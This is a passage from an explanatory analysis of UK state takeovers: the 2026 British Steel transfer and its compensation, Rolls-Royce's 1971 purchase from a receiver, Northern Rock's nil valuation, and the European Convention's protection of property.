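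The government had a reason to avoid a vote in advance, which would have revealed the takeover date to Jingye. That reason did not apply to a vote afterwards. UK Parliament's *Modification of the Law (British Steel Limited Property Transfer) Regulations 2026* (2026) shows that the other set of regulations used the "made affirmative" procedure, under which regulations take effect at once but lapse unless Parliament approves them within a set time. Using this procedure for the transfer would have kept the date secret beforehand and still given Parliament a vote. But banks and suppliers might then not have known for several weeks whether the state would keep the business.

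Ministers needed the second set of regulations because the transfer conflicted with other laws. The bill let them change or set aside existing law to make a takeover work. Lord Sharpe and Lord Hunt proposed deleting this power after the Lords Constitution Committee published its report on 24 June. They described their proposal as following the committee's recommendation, according to UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*. The power stayed in the bill, and ministers used it for British Steel.

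Ministers probably wanted this power because a large company is subject to many laws, and a government taking one over in a hurry may find a conflict that nobody expected. But ministers who can remove legal obstacles as they find them can also remove protections that Parliament meant to keep. A narrower power might have listed the laws that ministers could change, though it would have been less useful if the unexpected problem came from an unlisted law.

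In September the Lords committee that scrutinises regulations drew the transfer regulations to the House's attention as politically or legally important. The joint committee that checks regulations for legal and technical defects considered them in September and October and reported no problem to either House. The objection period then ended with the regulations still in force.

### Compensation and the independent valuer

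Under the bill, once ministers took a steelmaker's shares or property, they had to make regulations setting up a compensation scheme. Both Houses had to approve the regulations. The bill did not set a price or require payment before the takeover, so the state could own the business for months before anyone knew what it would cost.

As introduced, the bill allowed the compensation regulations to have an independent valuer decide the amount, but did not require it. Lord Leong, for the government, proposed amendments that would make the valuer compulsory and change the description of the valuer's job from "determining an amount of compensation" to carrying out a valuation, according to UK Parliament. The new description could matter to the owner because the regulations might adjust the valuer's figure, whereas a valuer who determines the compensation decides what the state pays. The effect will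 depend largely on the regulations, which can also contain valuation assumptions, the things a valuer has to treat as true whether or not they are.

Steelmaking leaves polluted land, and both Houses argued about who should pay to clean it up. In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat Sarah Olney proposed that the state pay no compensation until ministers had published the valuer's estimate of the company's environmental liabilities, according to Parallel Parliament. Eurometal's *UK nationalisation bill heads for final Commons consideration* reports that the Lords later amended the bill to require the valuation to reflect environmental, pension, and health and safety liabilities.

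This could reduce the payment to nothing. Suppose Fenside's factory would be worth £10 million on clean land, but the land is polluted and would cost £7 million to clean. If the state takes the land and has to clean it, a fair price would be £3 million. If the cleaning costs £12 million, the fair price is zero. But if the state takes the factory and leaves the cleaning bill with Marsh's old company, deducting the £7 million would make Marsh pay for the cleaning twice. A fair valuation after a property transfer therefore has to deduct only the liabilities that moved with the property.

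McDougall told MPs that ministers would make regulations in the autumn to appoint a valuer, and that the compensation "could be nil". He mentioned that British Steel had been running at a loss for some time. A loss-making company's land and machinery can still be worth something to a buyer.

Within days, Jingye demanded compensation, as ABC News reported in *Chinese company demands compensation from the UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026). In late August it was still asking for compensation for "all of the group's losses", according to Arnoldi's *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (2026). This is different from asking for the value of what the state took. If Marsh had spent £30 million on a factory that was worth £10 million when the state took it, the value would be £10 million and the other £20 million would be a loss from before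 the takeover. A valuer would normally ignore that loss, but Jingye is also relying on international law, which has its own rules.

The government published a memorandum on the bill's human-rights implications the day it introduced the bill. But the bill left most of the rules on payment to regulations, so the memorandum could not settle whether Jingye would receive fair compensation under the Convention. The compensation regulations, unlike the Act, are therefore an obvious target for a legal challenge.

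No compensation regulations were on Parliament's list in early September. Ministers do not appear to have named a valuer by early December, although an appointment may have gone unnoticed.

The 2026 Act could also apply to Speciality Steel UK, a steelmaker in South Yorkshire. A court ordered its liquidation in August 2025, and the Official Receiver, a public official who handles insolvent companies, took charge of it. Ministers might not need the Act to acquire its business, because a liquidator's job is to sell the company's assets to pay its creditors, and the state can buy those assets like anyone else.

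## Rolls-Royce, 1971: buying the assets of a failed company

A government may be able to buy a failed company's business without forcing anyone to sell. Edward Heath's Conservative government did this with Rolls-Royce in 1971. The company, famous for its cars, mainly made aircraft engines, including many of the Royal Air Force's. It collapsed on 4 February, and by 17 February Parliament had passed an Act that let ministers use public money to buy whichever parts of the business they wanted.

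### How one engine ruined the company

In 1968 Rolls-Royce agreed to develop a new engine, the RB211, for an airliner that the American manufacturer Lockheed was designing. It promised the engines at a fixed price and accepted penalties for late delivery. In a Commons debate in February 1971, the aviation minister, Frederick Corfield, said that the expected cost of launching the engine had risen from £75 million the previous July to £135 million soon afterwards and £170 million by January (Hansard, *Provision for acquisition etc*).

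Each engine would also cost Rolls-Royce about £110,000 more to build than Lockheed had agreed to pay. Deliveries would be 6 to 12 months late. In the Lords debate (Hansard), Lord McCorquodale mentioned an estimate that a six-month delay could cost about £50 million in penalties.

The government had promised £42 million towards the engine in November 1970, and banks another £18 million, but neither sum had been paid when the directors gave up on the contract. The directors calculated that the money already spent on the engine, plus the cost of abandoning it, would probably exceed the company's net tangible assets, meaning its physical and financial assets minus its debts. They then asked the trustees for its secured lenders to appoint a receiver.

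A receiver takes control of a company's assets for lenders whose loans are secured on them, and can run the business while looking for buyers. Secured lenders have first claim on most of the money raised. Unsecured creditors, such as suppliers with unpaid bills, come later, and shareholders come last. The Rolls-Royce receiver was Rupert Nicholson, a partner at the accountants Peat Marwick Mitchell.

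### Why ministers let it fail first

The government could have lent Rolls-Royce more money or bought its shares. Corfield told MPs on 4 February that the company needed about £150 million, and that Lockheed might still make large claims for lateness, though nobody could estimate how large (Hansard, 1971). A Labour MP reminded him that he had rejected nationalisation before Christmas. Corfield replied that taking over the company then would have exposed the state to all the penalties in the Lockheed contract.

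Shareholders are not liable for a company's debts, so the state could have owned the shares and still let Rolls-Royce default. But Lockheed would then have been dealing with a company that the British government owned and had chosen not to rescue. The government's lawyers had also warned that continuing to finance the insolvent company might make the government liable for all of its obligations, according to a report in *The Times* quoted in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1971).

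Ministers also said that company law left them no time to renegotiate. Section 332 of the Companies Act 1948 penalised carrying on a business with intent to defraud its creditors, and lawyers for both the company and the government thought the directors risked breaking it. Joel Barnett, a Labour MP and accountant, called this nonsense, because directors who kept trading to pay all the creditors would not be defrauding them. Barnett had the better argument on the wording, but Cecil Parkinson, a Conservative accountant, pointed out that the directors had been searching the City for money to pay that week's wages, so the company could not have lasted long without government money.

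Lord Watkinson, a former aviation minister, thought it was right in principle to let the company fail. He believed its managers had gambled and should bear the consequences, after which the government could "pick up the bits".

### An Act that only authorised spending

The *Rolls-Royce (Purchase) Act 1971* has one substantive section. It lets ministers, with the Treasury's approval, spend public money on acquiring "any part of the undertaking and assets" of Rolls-Royce or its subsidiaries, and on running whatever they acquire. They can do this through a state-owned company, which they can fund by buying its shares or lending it money. The section also lifts an older restriction that stopped ministers from producing civil aircraft.

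The Act contains no vesting date, no power to override contracts and no compensation scheme, so ministers had to agree terms with the receiver, who could refuse. T. L. Iremonger, a Conservative MP, pointed out that a foreign company could make a higher offer, which the receiver would have a duty to accept. In 2026, by contrast, ministers could move British Steel's property into state ownership overnight by making regulations.

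Corfield told MPs that compulsory powers would have needed a hybrid bill, which would have taken too long. If negotiations failed, ministers could come back to Parliament for more powers. He also thought a foreign bidder would need time to investigate such a large business. The former technology minister Tony Benn asked whether ministers could already buy Rolls-Royce by agreement under the Industrial Expansion Act. Corfield said they probably could, but that the government preferred to ask Parliament for a specific Act. The 1971 Act may therefore have been unnecessary for the purchase itself.

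The bill moved quickly. Corfield presented it on 8 February, and Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 11 February 1971* (1971) shows that MPs took its second reading and committee stage in a single sitting, which ran into the early hours. The government asked the Lords to take all their stages on 15 February.

MPs on both sides complained about the unlimited spending. Stanley McMaster, an Ulster Unionist, called the bill a blank cheque, and Labour's Arthur Lewis wanted an independent inquiry before he would support it. Corfield answered that nobody could value such a large company in a week. This explained why the bill had no price, but Parliament could still have set a maximum and made ministers return if they needed more.

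MPs still had to approve the money through the government's annual spending plans, but this was a weak check once ministers had committed to buying. When ministers settled the price in 1973, the plans contained only a token sum, and the minister said he might need to draw on an emergency fund before Parliament approved the rest.

### The purchase from the receiver

The government set up an ordinary limited company, Rolls-Royce (1971) Ltd, and owned all its shares. Hansard's *Rolls Royce Limited* (1971) names the new company's chairman as Lord Cole, who had led the old company's board when it called in the receiver.

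On 17 March the two Rolls-Royce companies, the receiver and the government signed heads of agreement, an outline of the deal. According to Hansard (1971), they had not yet decided exactly which assets to include. They would negotiate a fair price, and if they could not agree, an expert would set a binding one. The state could therefore take over the business before anyone knew the price, as it later did with British Steel, but in Rolls-Royce's case the seller had agreed to this.

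The new company bought the aircraft-engine business and the marine and industrial gas turbine businesses, which ministers considered important to defence and to customers abroad. The receiver kept the car and diesel-engine businesses. NZPA-Reuter's *New Rolls company* reported that he moved them into another company in March. Accountancy Age's *Obituary* of Nicholson dates the sale of the aircraft-engine business to May 1971 and the car company's stock-market flotation to 1973.

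MPs wanted to know how the government would value the assets. A half-built engine might be worth little more than scrap if the factory closed, but much more to a business that could finish and sell it. Corfield expected to value most of the assets as parts of a working business. If a factory's land was worth more than the factory, the receiver could ask for the land's value.

Corfield's deputy, David Price, said that a serious foreign offer could force the government to pay more. Barnett replied that Lockheed could then bid enough to recover everything Rolls-Royce owed it, and the government would have to beat the offer. Price said ministers would call the bluff of any bidder who was only driving up the price, but he did not explain how they would recognise such a bidder.

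The price took more than two years to settle. In June 1973 the minister Michael Heseltine announced a total of £87.5 million, of which the receiver already had £30 million (Hansard (1973)). The remaining payment would be reduced by the value of $21 million in advance payments on the RB211. The settlement also resolved many other claims between the two sides. They reached it during a hearing before W. E. Parker, the independent expert, who considered the price reasonable and fair to both.

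### The debts left behind

Buying the assets let the new company avoid the old company's debts and its contract with Lockheed. Lockheed could claim damages from the old Rolls-Royce, but it would have to share whatever money was available with the other unsecured creditors. Lockheed could not make the new company deliver engines at the old price.

This strengthened Britain's position in the negotiations. Before the collapse, Corfield had asked Lockheed's chairman, Daniel Haughton, about paying more for the engines and dropping claims for lateness. Haughton could not promise either at such short notice. After the collapse, Lockheed had to choose between a new contract and a claim against an insolvent company. Its airliner had no other suitable engine. One Labour MP said that fitting a different one would mean redesigning the aircraft and would take at least three years.

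The receiver kept the RB211 programme running during the talks. By late May, according to a parliamentary question (Hansard, 1971), Lockheed had made new contractual arrangements with Rolls-Royce (1971) Ltd. The purchase had freed Britain from the old contract, but Lockheed had money problems of its own, and saving the project also took help from the American government (Heitmann, 2023, *Rolls-Royce Declares Bankruptcy*).

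The same legal separation hurt Rolls-Royce's suppliers, because their unpaid bills also stayed with the old company. John Gilbert, a Labour MP, explained why ministers could not easily help them by paying more for the assets. If the old company owed suppliers £20 million and Lockheed had a valid claim for £80 million, Lockheed would receive 80p of every extra pound available to these creditors. Yet if the suppliers went bankrupt, the new company would struggle to build engines.

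Corfield said the creditors were a matter for the receiver. The government could have helped suppliers directly, without putting more money through the insolvency. Lord McCorquodale objected that the country could not rescue the subcontractors in every bankruptcy. This was a reasonable argument against a general rule, but the government had already made an exception for Rolls-Royce, and the new company needed many of the same suppliers.

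Some suppliers also complained that they had continued to give Rolls-Royce credit because they believed the government's £42 million was certain. In December 1970 Corfield had told Barnett in the Commons that the company would get the money whatever its accountants found, and he corrected this only in a private letter. He admitted the mistake but said his other public statements had made the condition clear. *The Times* reported that leading City lawyers thought the government had been bound to pay.

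### What creditors and shareholders received

Barnett called the plan "nationalisation without compensation" because he expected shareholders to get nothing and unsecured creditors very little. But according to Accountancy Age, Nicholson eventually raised £350 million in total, and shareholders received 64.5p a share. Since shareholders normally get nothing until a company has paid its creditors, this suggests that suppliers with valid claims were eventually paid what Rolls-Royce owed them. The engine business brought in £87.5 million, only a quarter of the total, so these payouts depended heavily on the assets the state did not buy.

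These figures come from the receiver's obituary, as does the claim that none of Rolls-Royce's 80,000 employees lost their jobs. That claim is hard to believe, because the board had said substantial redundancies were inevitable.

Eventual payment also did little to help a small supplier that needed cash in 1971. That December, Corfield still could not say what unsecured creditors would receive, because the price of the engine business was unsettled (Hansard (1971)). These creditors had no separate representative in the price negotiations, although a minister said the receiver would consider their interests (Hansard (1971)). Barnett was too pessimistic about the final payout, but he was right that the method put suppliers at serious risk while they waited.

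### Why the purchase worked

Rolls-Royce's insolvency gave the government a willing seller. The receiver's job was to raise money for creditors, and he had little reason to keep a business that was expensive to run. A solvent owner such as Alphabet could refuse to sell an AI lab. The government would then need compulsory powers, such as those it used to take Northern Rock's shares in 2008.

Insolvency also let the state buy the assets without taking on the debts or cheating the creditors, as long as it paid a fair price. If a healthy company sold its best assets cheaply to the state and kept its debts, its creditors could challenge the sale.

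It also helped that Rolls-Royce's main factories and staff were in Britain, where the receiver could hand over a working business. Its American assets were less secure. Phillip Whitehead, an MP for Derby, where Rolls-Royce had its main works, warned that American creditors might seize more than 200 patents held in the United States. The purchase Act gave ministers no power to prevent this.

### Sixteen years of state ownership

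Labour MPs tried to write permanent public ownership into the bill, but lost by 295 votes to 255. A Conservative, Peter Emery, wanted public ownership to end in 1975 unless the Commons agreed to extend it. Corfield, who remarked that temporary arrangements very often become permanent, refused to set a date because doing so might weaken the government's position in a sale or hinder a European merger.

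The government said it would let the company's board run the business commercially. A memorandum that Benn published in 1974 (Hansard, 1974) described the government as the company's sole shareholder, banker and main customer. The board needed the government's agreement to enter new fields or sell a significant part of the business, and had to consult ministers on senior appointments.

These roles could conflict. The government required Rolls-Royce to cancel contracts to maintain aircraft engines for Chile. On the day Benn published the memorandum, an MP asked whether he would compensate the company for this, and he said no.

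Heitmann dates the start of the company's recovery to the mid-1970s. The state sold it on the stock market in 1987.

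## Northern Rock, 2008: taking the shares and paying nothing

In February 2008 the British government took all the shares in Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, without its shareholders' consent. The market price of 90p a share valued the bank at about £379 million, and its books showed £1.6 billion more in assets than in debts. The shareholders received nothing, because Parliament had required the independent valuer to value the shares as if the state had taken back its emergency loans, and on that basis he found them worthless. Shareholders challenged this in the British courts until 2013 and at the European Court of Human Rights, and lost each time.

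### The run and the emergency loans

Northern Rock was a former building society and the UK's fifth-largest mortgage lender. It relied less on savers' deposits than most British banks did, and much more on borrowing from other financial institutions and selling bonds backed by its mortgages. In August 2007 trouble in the American mortgage market made lenders nervous, and this funding stopped.

The bank's mortgages were mostly sound, but it couldn't turn them into cash quickly enough to pay what it owed. A homeowner with a £300,000 house, no savings and a £200,000 debt due tomorrow has the same problem. The High Court's *SRM Global Master Fund Lp v The Commissioners of Her Majesty's Treasury* (2009) explains that bankers would call such a bank solvent because its assets exceed its debts, while insolvency law can treat it as insolvent because it cannot pay on time. In the litigation that followed,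 the shareholders stressed that the bank's assets exceeded its debts, and the Treasury stressed that it could not pay on time.

On the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that Northern Rock was getting emergency help. Savers withdrew £4.45 billion, about a fifth of the bank's retail deposits, between 14 and 17 September. The Bank of England started lending to it on the 14th, and on the 17th the Chancellor promised to guarantee existing deposits. Northern Rock had used up almost all of the first loan by 9 October and needed more. By the end of the year the Bank of England had lent it about £27 billion, and the Treasury had given guarantees of about £29 billion.

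Northern Rock paid a premium rate of interest and extra fees for this help. According to the Upper Tribunal's *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011), when the state took its shares, Northern Rock still owed the Bank of England £25.3 billion, nearly a quarter of its total debts, and had pledged assets worth more than twice the amount it owed the Bank. The Bank could demand repayment at any time, which later counted heavily against the shareholders.

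Ministers spent the winter hoping for a private buyer. By February only two proposals remained, one from a consortium led by Virgin and one from Northern Rock's management, and both needed continuing state support. Under Virgin's plan, taxpayers would have shared in the profits only if the business became worth at least £2.7 billion to its investors. The Chancellor rejected both proposals on 17 February. He also faced a deadline of 17 March, when the European Commission wanted either a plan to restructure or close the bank or proof that it had repaid the aid.

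### The 2008 Act and its two orders

Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 on 21 February, four days after the Chancellor's announcement. The Act let the Treasury transfer the shares or property of any authorised British deposit-taker, so it applied to a class of companies, as the steel Act did in 2026. The Treasury had to consider the transfer desirable to keep the financial system stable in the face of a serious threat, or to protect the public interest after the Treasury had given the bank financial help to preserve stability.

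The Act's main power lasted only one year. The government also used the Act on Bradford & Bingley, Heritable and Kaupthing during the financial crisis.

The Treasury made the Northern Rock transfer order on the day the Act passed. At the start of 22 February the shares vested in the Treasury Solicitor, a government lawyer who held them for the Treasury. Because only the shares changed hands, Northern Rock still owed its debt to the Bank of England, and its branches could open that morning without anyone moving savings accounts to a new company.

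A separate compensation order followed on 12 March, after both Houses had approved a draft. It entitled each shareholder to the value of their shares immediately before the transfer, as decided by an independent valuer. In September the Treasury appointed Andrew Caldwell as valuer after a competitive tender. A dissatisfied shareholder could ask him to review his decision and then appeal to a tribunal. The tribunal could send the valuation back to him only if his decision was unreasonable, and it could not set its own figure.

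### What the valuer had to assume

The Act set two assumptions for valuing any bank whose shares the state took under it. Caldwell had to assume that the Bank of England and the Treasury had withdrawn all their financial help, which for Northern Rock meant both the loans and the guarantees. He also had to assume that they would give no more help, apart from the Bank of England's routine lending in the money markets. Without the second assumption, a buyer might have paid something for the chance of another rescue.

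The compensation order added two assumptions that the Act allowed but did not require. Caldwell had to assume that Northern Rock could not continue as a going concern, so he could not value it as a business that would keep making new loans and profits. He also had to assume that it was in administration, an insolvency procedure in which an outsider takes over a company and runs it or sells its assets, mainly for the benefit of its creditors. The shares would then be worth only what was left after the creditors were paid.

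Both sides agreed in the High Court that the order's assumptions added nothing in practice, because without state money Northern Rock would have had to stop trading and go into administration anyway. Whether an assumption was in the order or the Act still mattered legally, because courts can quash an order but not an Act, and the assumptions that did the most damage to the shareholders were in the Act.

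Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 96, including 25 owed to the state, so its shareholders' stake is 4. A valuer has to assume that the bank has already repaid the 25 in cash. To raise the money at once, the bank has to sell assets at a 15% discount, so it must sell assets worth 29.4 (25 divided by 0.85). That leaves assets of 70.6 and debts of 71, so the shares are worth nothing.

If the bank could have sold its assets at full value, it would have had assets of 75 and debts of 71, still leaving the shareholders their 4. The loss therefore comes from the discount on a hurried sale. At a discount of 10%, the shareholders would have kept about 1.2.

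Caldwell's calculation worked the same way. Northern Rock's balance sheet for February 2008 showed assets of £106.3 billion and debts of £104.7 billion. He assumed the bank had repaid the state's loans and some accrued interest by using its cash, selling some government bonds at full value, and selling £27.1 billion of mortgages at a 15% discount. The discount cost the bank £4.1 billion, which turned a surplus of £1.6 billion into a deficit of £2.4 billion. On these figures, a discount of about 7% would have wiped out the surplus.

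He then estimated that the deficit would grow to £5.7 billion by the end of 2013 as an administrator gradually ran down the rest of the bank. Part of the increase was interest, which creditors are entitled to while they wait. He valued the shares at nil in March 2010 and, after a review, reached the same answer that October.

### The challenge to the assumptions

Two hedge funds, SRM and RAB, which together had owned almost a fifth of Northern Rock's ordinary shares, went to court long before the valuation was finished. Some of the bank's roughly 150,000 small shareholders joined them, including Dennis Grainger, a former employee. They accepted that the nationalisation was lawful but argued that the valuation assumptions would leave them with little or nothing, in breach of Article 1 of Protocol No. 1, and that the valuer should have been free to value the shares as he found them.

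The shareholders' best argument was that the state had already been well paid for its help. It had charged high interest and fees, held good security and expected to get its money back, and ministers had spoken of keeping the proceeds of a later sale. In Strasbourg the shareholders compared the government to someone who saves another person's perishable goods and deserves a reward, but has no right to keep the goods.

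The High Court replied that nobody else would have lent to Northern Rock, so there was no market price to compare with what the state had charged. Northern Rock also had no right to the loans. If the state had refused to lend in September 2007 and nationalised the bank then, it could fairly have paid the price of a failed company. The court saw no reason why lending for five months should oblige taxpayers to pay more. It was also fair for taxpayers to benefit if the bank did well in public ownership, since they carried the risk that it would do badly.

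The shareholders also said the assumptions were untrue, because the government would never have called in its loans and let the bank collapse. The court thought this irrelevant. It asked whether the shareholders had a right to continued support, and the Bank of England had lent on terms that let it demand repayment at any time. Eddie George, then its governor, had warned in a 1993 lecture that no bank should count on being rescued. The Bank of England had made only four such rescues before Northern Rock, while 31 British banks had failed since the crisis of the mid-1970s.

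This answer is legally sound, but the assumptions excluded the hope of more public money, which investors were willing to pay for. Investors care what the state will probably do, whether or not it has to do it. The court's better point was that the state itself was the buyer. If the price had included the hope of more support, taxpayers would have been paying shareholders for money that taxpayers themselves were expected to provide.

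The hedge funds weakened their case by buying more shares after the Treasury announced, on 21 January 2008, that compensation would exclude the value of state support if it nationalised Northern Rock. In February SRM bought more than five million further shares and RAB more than 1.6 million, betting that a private buyer would take over the bank instead. The judges expressed sympathy for Grainger and the other long-standing investors, who had made no such bet. But nobody asked the court to treat small shareholders differently, and it saw no basis for doing so, because their shares were identical to the hedge funds' and had the same value.

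The shareholders also argued that the state should not profit from its own mistakes. The head of the Financial Services Authority, then the banking regulator, had admitted that its supervision of Northern Rock fell below the standard he expected. The High Court was prepared to assume that the shareholders could prove a regulatory failure, but held that this would not help them. It reasoned that the regulators' duties existed to protect depositors and the financial system, and that Northern Rock's own managers were mainly responsible for its business model, which the shareholders could have rejected.

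The judges found the procedural complaint the most persuasive. Caldwell had to accept the assumptions, so the shareholders could not offer him evidence against them. The shareholders relied on a Greek case, *Katikaridis*, about a law that presumed landowners beside a main road gained when the state improved it. The law reduced their compensation accordingly, even when the state built a flyover that cut their businesses off from the traffic. The Strasbourg court had found a violation because the owners had no chance to prove the presumption wrong in their case.

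The High Court distinguished the Greek law on the ground that the Greek law had presumed a fact that could be false. In Northern Rock's case, the assumption about state support expressed a policy on who should benefit from public money, and the shareholders did not dispute the facts behind it. The distinction is reasonable, but a government could describe many convenient presumptions as policy, so the distinction protects owners only if a court also checks that the policy is fair.

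The Court of Appeal dismissed the shareholders' appeal in July 2009. *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Treasury Commisioners* (2009), a case summary by the barristers' chambers Maitland Chambers, reports that the court agreed with the High Court about the policy and added that judicial review gave the shareholders a fair way to challenge it. The two courts differed about how much latitude, or "margin of appreciation", the state should have. The High Court would have allowed less than for the nationalisation of a whole industry, because ministers had chosen public ownership by comparing what each option would cost taxpayers. The Court of Appeal allowed a wide margin because it saw the takeover as part of a strategy to protect the economy. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

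### The answer from Strasbourg

In July 2012 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously declared the complaint inadmissible in *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom*, so the case ended without a full judgment on the merits. The court agreed that the state deserved wide latitude during a financial crisis. Its main reason for accepting the assumptions was moral hazard, the danger that people take bigger risks when they expect someone else to cover their losses. If Northern Rock's shareholders had kept the value created by a public rescue, the owners and managers of other banks might have relied on being rescued too.

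This reason is strong enough to support the result, but other parts of the decision are less convincing. The court took the nil valuation to mean that the bank's assets did not cover its losses, but the books showed a surplus until Caldwell deducted the loss on an imaginary sale. The court also suggested that he could have made an allowance for regulatory failure if he had thought it fair. But his job was to value the shares, and the High Court had said that such an allowance would amount to a claim for damages.

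The shareholders had also complained that the government treated them worse than the owners of Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, two much larger banks. About a year after taking Northern Rock, the government supported them with over £60 billion, at first in secret, and let their shareholders keep some of their investment. The High Court dismissed this as irrelevant to a decision made earlier and in different circumstances, and the Strasbourg court did not discuss it in its reasons. The comparison is a problem for the argument about moral hazard, because investors who watched all three rescues could have concluded that the government would treat a big enough bank more gently.

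### The challenge to the nil valuation

More than 440 former shareholders appealed against Caldwell's valuation to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court. Harbinger, an investment firm with an interest in £277 million of preference shares, made almost all the arguments at the 2011 hearing. Preference shareholders would have been paid before ordinary shareholders from any surplus. The chairman of a shareholders' action group attended part of the hearing but couldn't afford a lawyer.

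This case was mainly about what "withdrawn" meant, whereas the earlier one had been about whether the assumptions were fair. The Act required the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its help "whether by the making of a demand for repayment or otherwise". Harbinger argued that a demand was therefore enough, and that Caldwell should have assumed only that the Bank of England had asked for its money back.

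On Harbinger's reading, Northern Rock would have entered administration still owing the £25 billion. An administrator could have sold the mortgages gradually over about five years, for much higher prices than in a hurried sale. The illustrative bank would enter administration with assets of 100 and debts of 96. If its assets sold at full value and covered the costs and interest along the way, the shareholders would keep their 4.

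Harbinger's fallback argument was that Caldwell could have assumed that Northern Rock repaid the loans by handing over mortgages at their book value. The illustrative bank would then give up assets of exactly 25, and its shareholders would again keep 4.

The Upper Tribunal rejected both readings. It reasoned that a borrower who has received a demand but has not yet paid still has the use of the money, so the help has not ended. It also considered other kinds of support, noting that a withdrawn guarantee no longer has any effect and that a lender who has agreed to a fixed term may have no right to demand early repayment. It concluded that the phrase about a demand described one way for a withdrawal to begin, though it had some doubt about why the drafter had included it.

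The tribunal also looked at the purpose of the Act, which was to prevent shareholders from benefiting from public money. Harbinger's own expert estimated that the Bank of England would have waited two years for full repayment in a gradual administration. The shareholders would have had that benefit during those two years. The fallback had a similar problem, because a lender is owed cash and does not have to accept assets at the borrower's valuation.

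Harbinger objected that nobody could sell £27 billion of mortgages in a day. It added that directors who repaid one lender just before their company became insolvent would breach their duties to the others. The tribunal answered that Parliament can require a valuer to assume something that could not happen, or could not lawfully happen. The assumption affected only the compensation, not Northern Rock's actual creditors. Harbinger's expert accepted that a 15% discount was right if the bank had to raise the cash at once.

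A harder objection came from the 2009 judgments, in which the Court of Appeal had said the assumptions were meant to put shareholders where they would have been if the state had never helped. But if the state had never lent Northern Rock £25 billion, the bank would not have needed to sell mortgages quickly to repay the loan. It would have gone into administration in September 2007, and the administrator might have sold its assets slowly. Caldwell's method could therefore leave shareholders worse off than if there had been no rescue.

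The tribunal replied that the judges had been using shorthand, and that Harbinger had not proved shareholders would have received anything without a rescue. Northern Rock's collapse might have caused a much wider crisis, in which its mortgages would have sold for very little. This reply addresses the lack of evidence, but it does not quite explain why the price should reflect a forced sale that probably would not have happened with or without the loans.

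The Court of Appeal upheld the nil valuation in 2013 by two judges to one. Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented Caldwell, reports in *Court of Appeal upholds Northern Rock valuation* (2013) that Lord Justice Lewison dissented. The majority found that Caldwell's reading complied with both the Convention and the EU's rules on state aid. The European Commission had said in 2008 that buying the shares would not count as aid to the shareholders if an independent valuer valued the bank as if it had no state support.

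The dissent suggests that the wording could reasonably be read either way, and whether any compensation was due depended on how it was read. Parliament could have avoided much of this litigation by stating that the valuer must assume the loans had been repaid.

### A permanent law for banks

The one-year power in the 2008 Act ran out in February 2009, and the Banking Act 2009 replaced it with a permanent system for dealing with failing banks. The authorities can use it only when a bank is failing or likely to fail. They can then transfer the bank to a private buyer or to a temporary "bridge bank" controlled by the Bank of England, or the Treasury can take it into temporary public ownership. In March 2023, the Bank of England used the 2009 Act to sell the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1.

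The conditions for public ownership are close to those of 2008. The Treasury must be satisfied that public ownership is necessary either to deal with a serious threat to the financial system or to protect the public interest where the Treasury has already given the bank financial help for the sake of stability. The payment rules also kept the main features of the Northern Rock scheme. An independent valuer must ignore state help beyond the Bank of England's ordinary market lending, and a compensation order can require the valuer to assume that the bank is in administration or cannot continue as a going concern.

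A permanent law makes sense for banks because savers can withdraw their money within days, before Parliament can act. It also lets investors know in advance how the state will value their shares, which Northern Rock's long-standing shareholders did not know when they bought theirs. Parliament later extended parts of the system to some other financial firms, but not to companies outside finance.

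## The right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights

The Northern Rock shareholders took their case to the European Court of Human Rights under Article 1 of Protocol No. 1, which protects property. Parliament can put almost any compensation terms into a nationalisation Act, but the United Kingdom may then have to defend them under this article.

Since 1982 the Strasbourg court has read the article as containing three rules. The general rule entitles everyone to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions. The deprivation rule lets states take property only in the public interest and under conditions set by law and the general principles of international law. The control rule lets states regulate how people use their property.

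If ministers took Marsh's shares in Fenside Castings, the imaginary company from earlier sections, they would deprive Marsh of a possession. If they left Marsh the shares but ordered Fenside to keep its furnace running, they would control the use of property. The general rule covers other kinds of interference. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), the city of Stockholm had permission to expropriate certain buildings, which in one case lasted 23 years, but never used it. The owners kept their buildings but found them hard to sell, and the court ruled in their favour. A government that threatened a company with nationalisation for many years might face a similar claim.

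The court nearly always expects the state to pay compensation for a deprivation of property, but only sometimes for a control on its use. In *Arc Time Freehold Income Authorised Fund and others v Secretary of State* (2025), a case on leasehold reform, the High Court said that an interference is likely to count as control if the owner can still make some meaningful use of the property. Orders under the 2025 steel Act would therefore probably count as control. But a harsh enough control can also require compensation. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled for a salmon fisherman named Mott because the Environment Agency had cut his permitted catch so far that his fishing right was almost worthless, and had paid him nothing.

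### How the court tests a takeover

The court asks whether the claimant had a possession, whether the state interfered with it, and whether the interference had a basis in law, served the public interest, and struck a fair balance between the public and the owner.

Shares and factories are clearly possessions, and vesting takes them from their owner. The claim has to come from that owner. If the state takes Fenside's factory, Fenside has to claim, because the Strasbourg court usually rejects claims by shareholders for harm done to their company. The natural claimant after the British Steel property transfer is therefore the company that lost the steelworks, though Jingye still owns that company and could tell it to sue.

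To have a basis in law, a takeover must follow domestic rules that people can find and are precise enough to rely on. A nationalisation Act with detailed regulations should meet this requirement. A takeover under general emergency powers would be easier to challenge, because those powers do not mention the permanent transfer of a company.

The court explained its approach to the public interest in *James and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986). The Leasehold Reform Act 1967 let many tenants with long leases buy their houses even if the landlord did not want to sell. The trustees of the Westminster estate had to sell 80 properties in Belgravia, one of London's richest districts. For 28 of them, the tenant paid roughly the value of the land and nothing for the house, because Parliament considered that tenants had already paid for the building through the original purchase price and years of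 repairs. The trustees argued that moving property from one private person to another could not be in the public interest, and that the Belgravia tenants did not need help.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the applicants. It held that it would accept a legislature's view of the public interest unless that view was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". It reasoned that people in a democracy can reasonably disagree about economic and social policy, and that national authorities know their own society better than an international court does. The judges still examined the facts behind the law, but they did not require proof that the taking was strictly necessary. The existence of a milder alternative was only one factor to consider.

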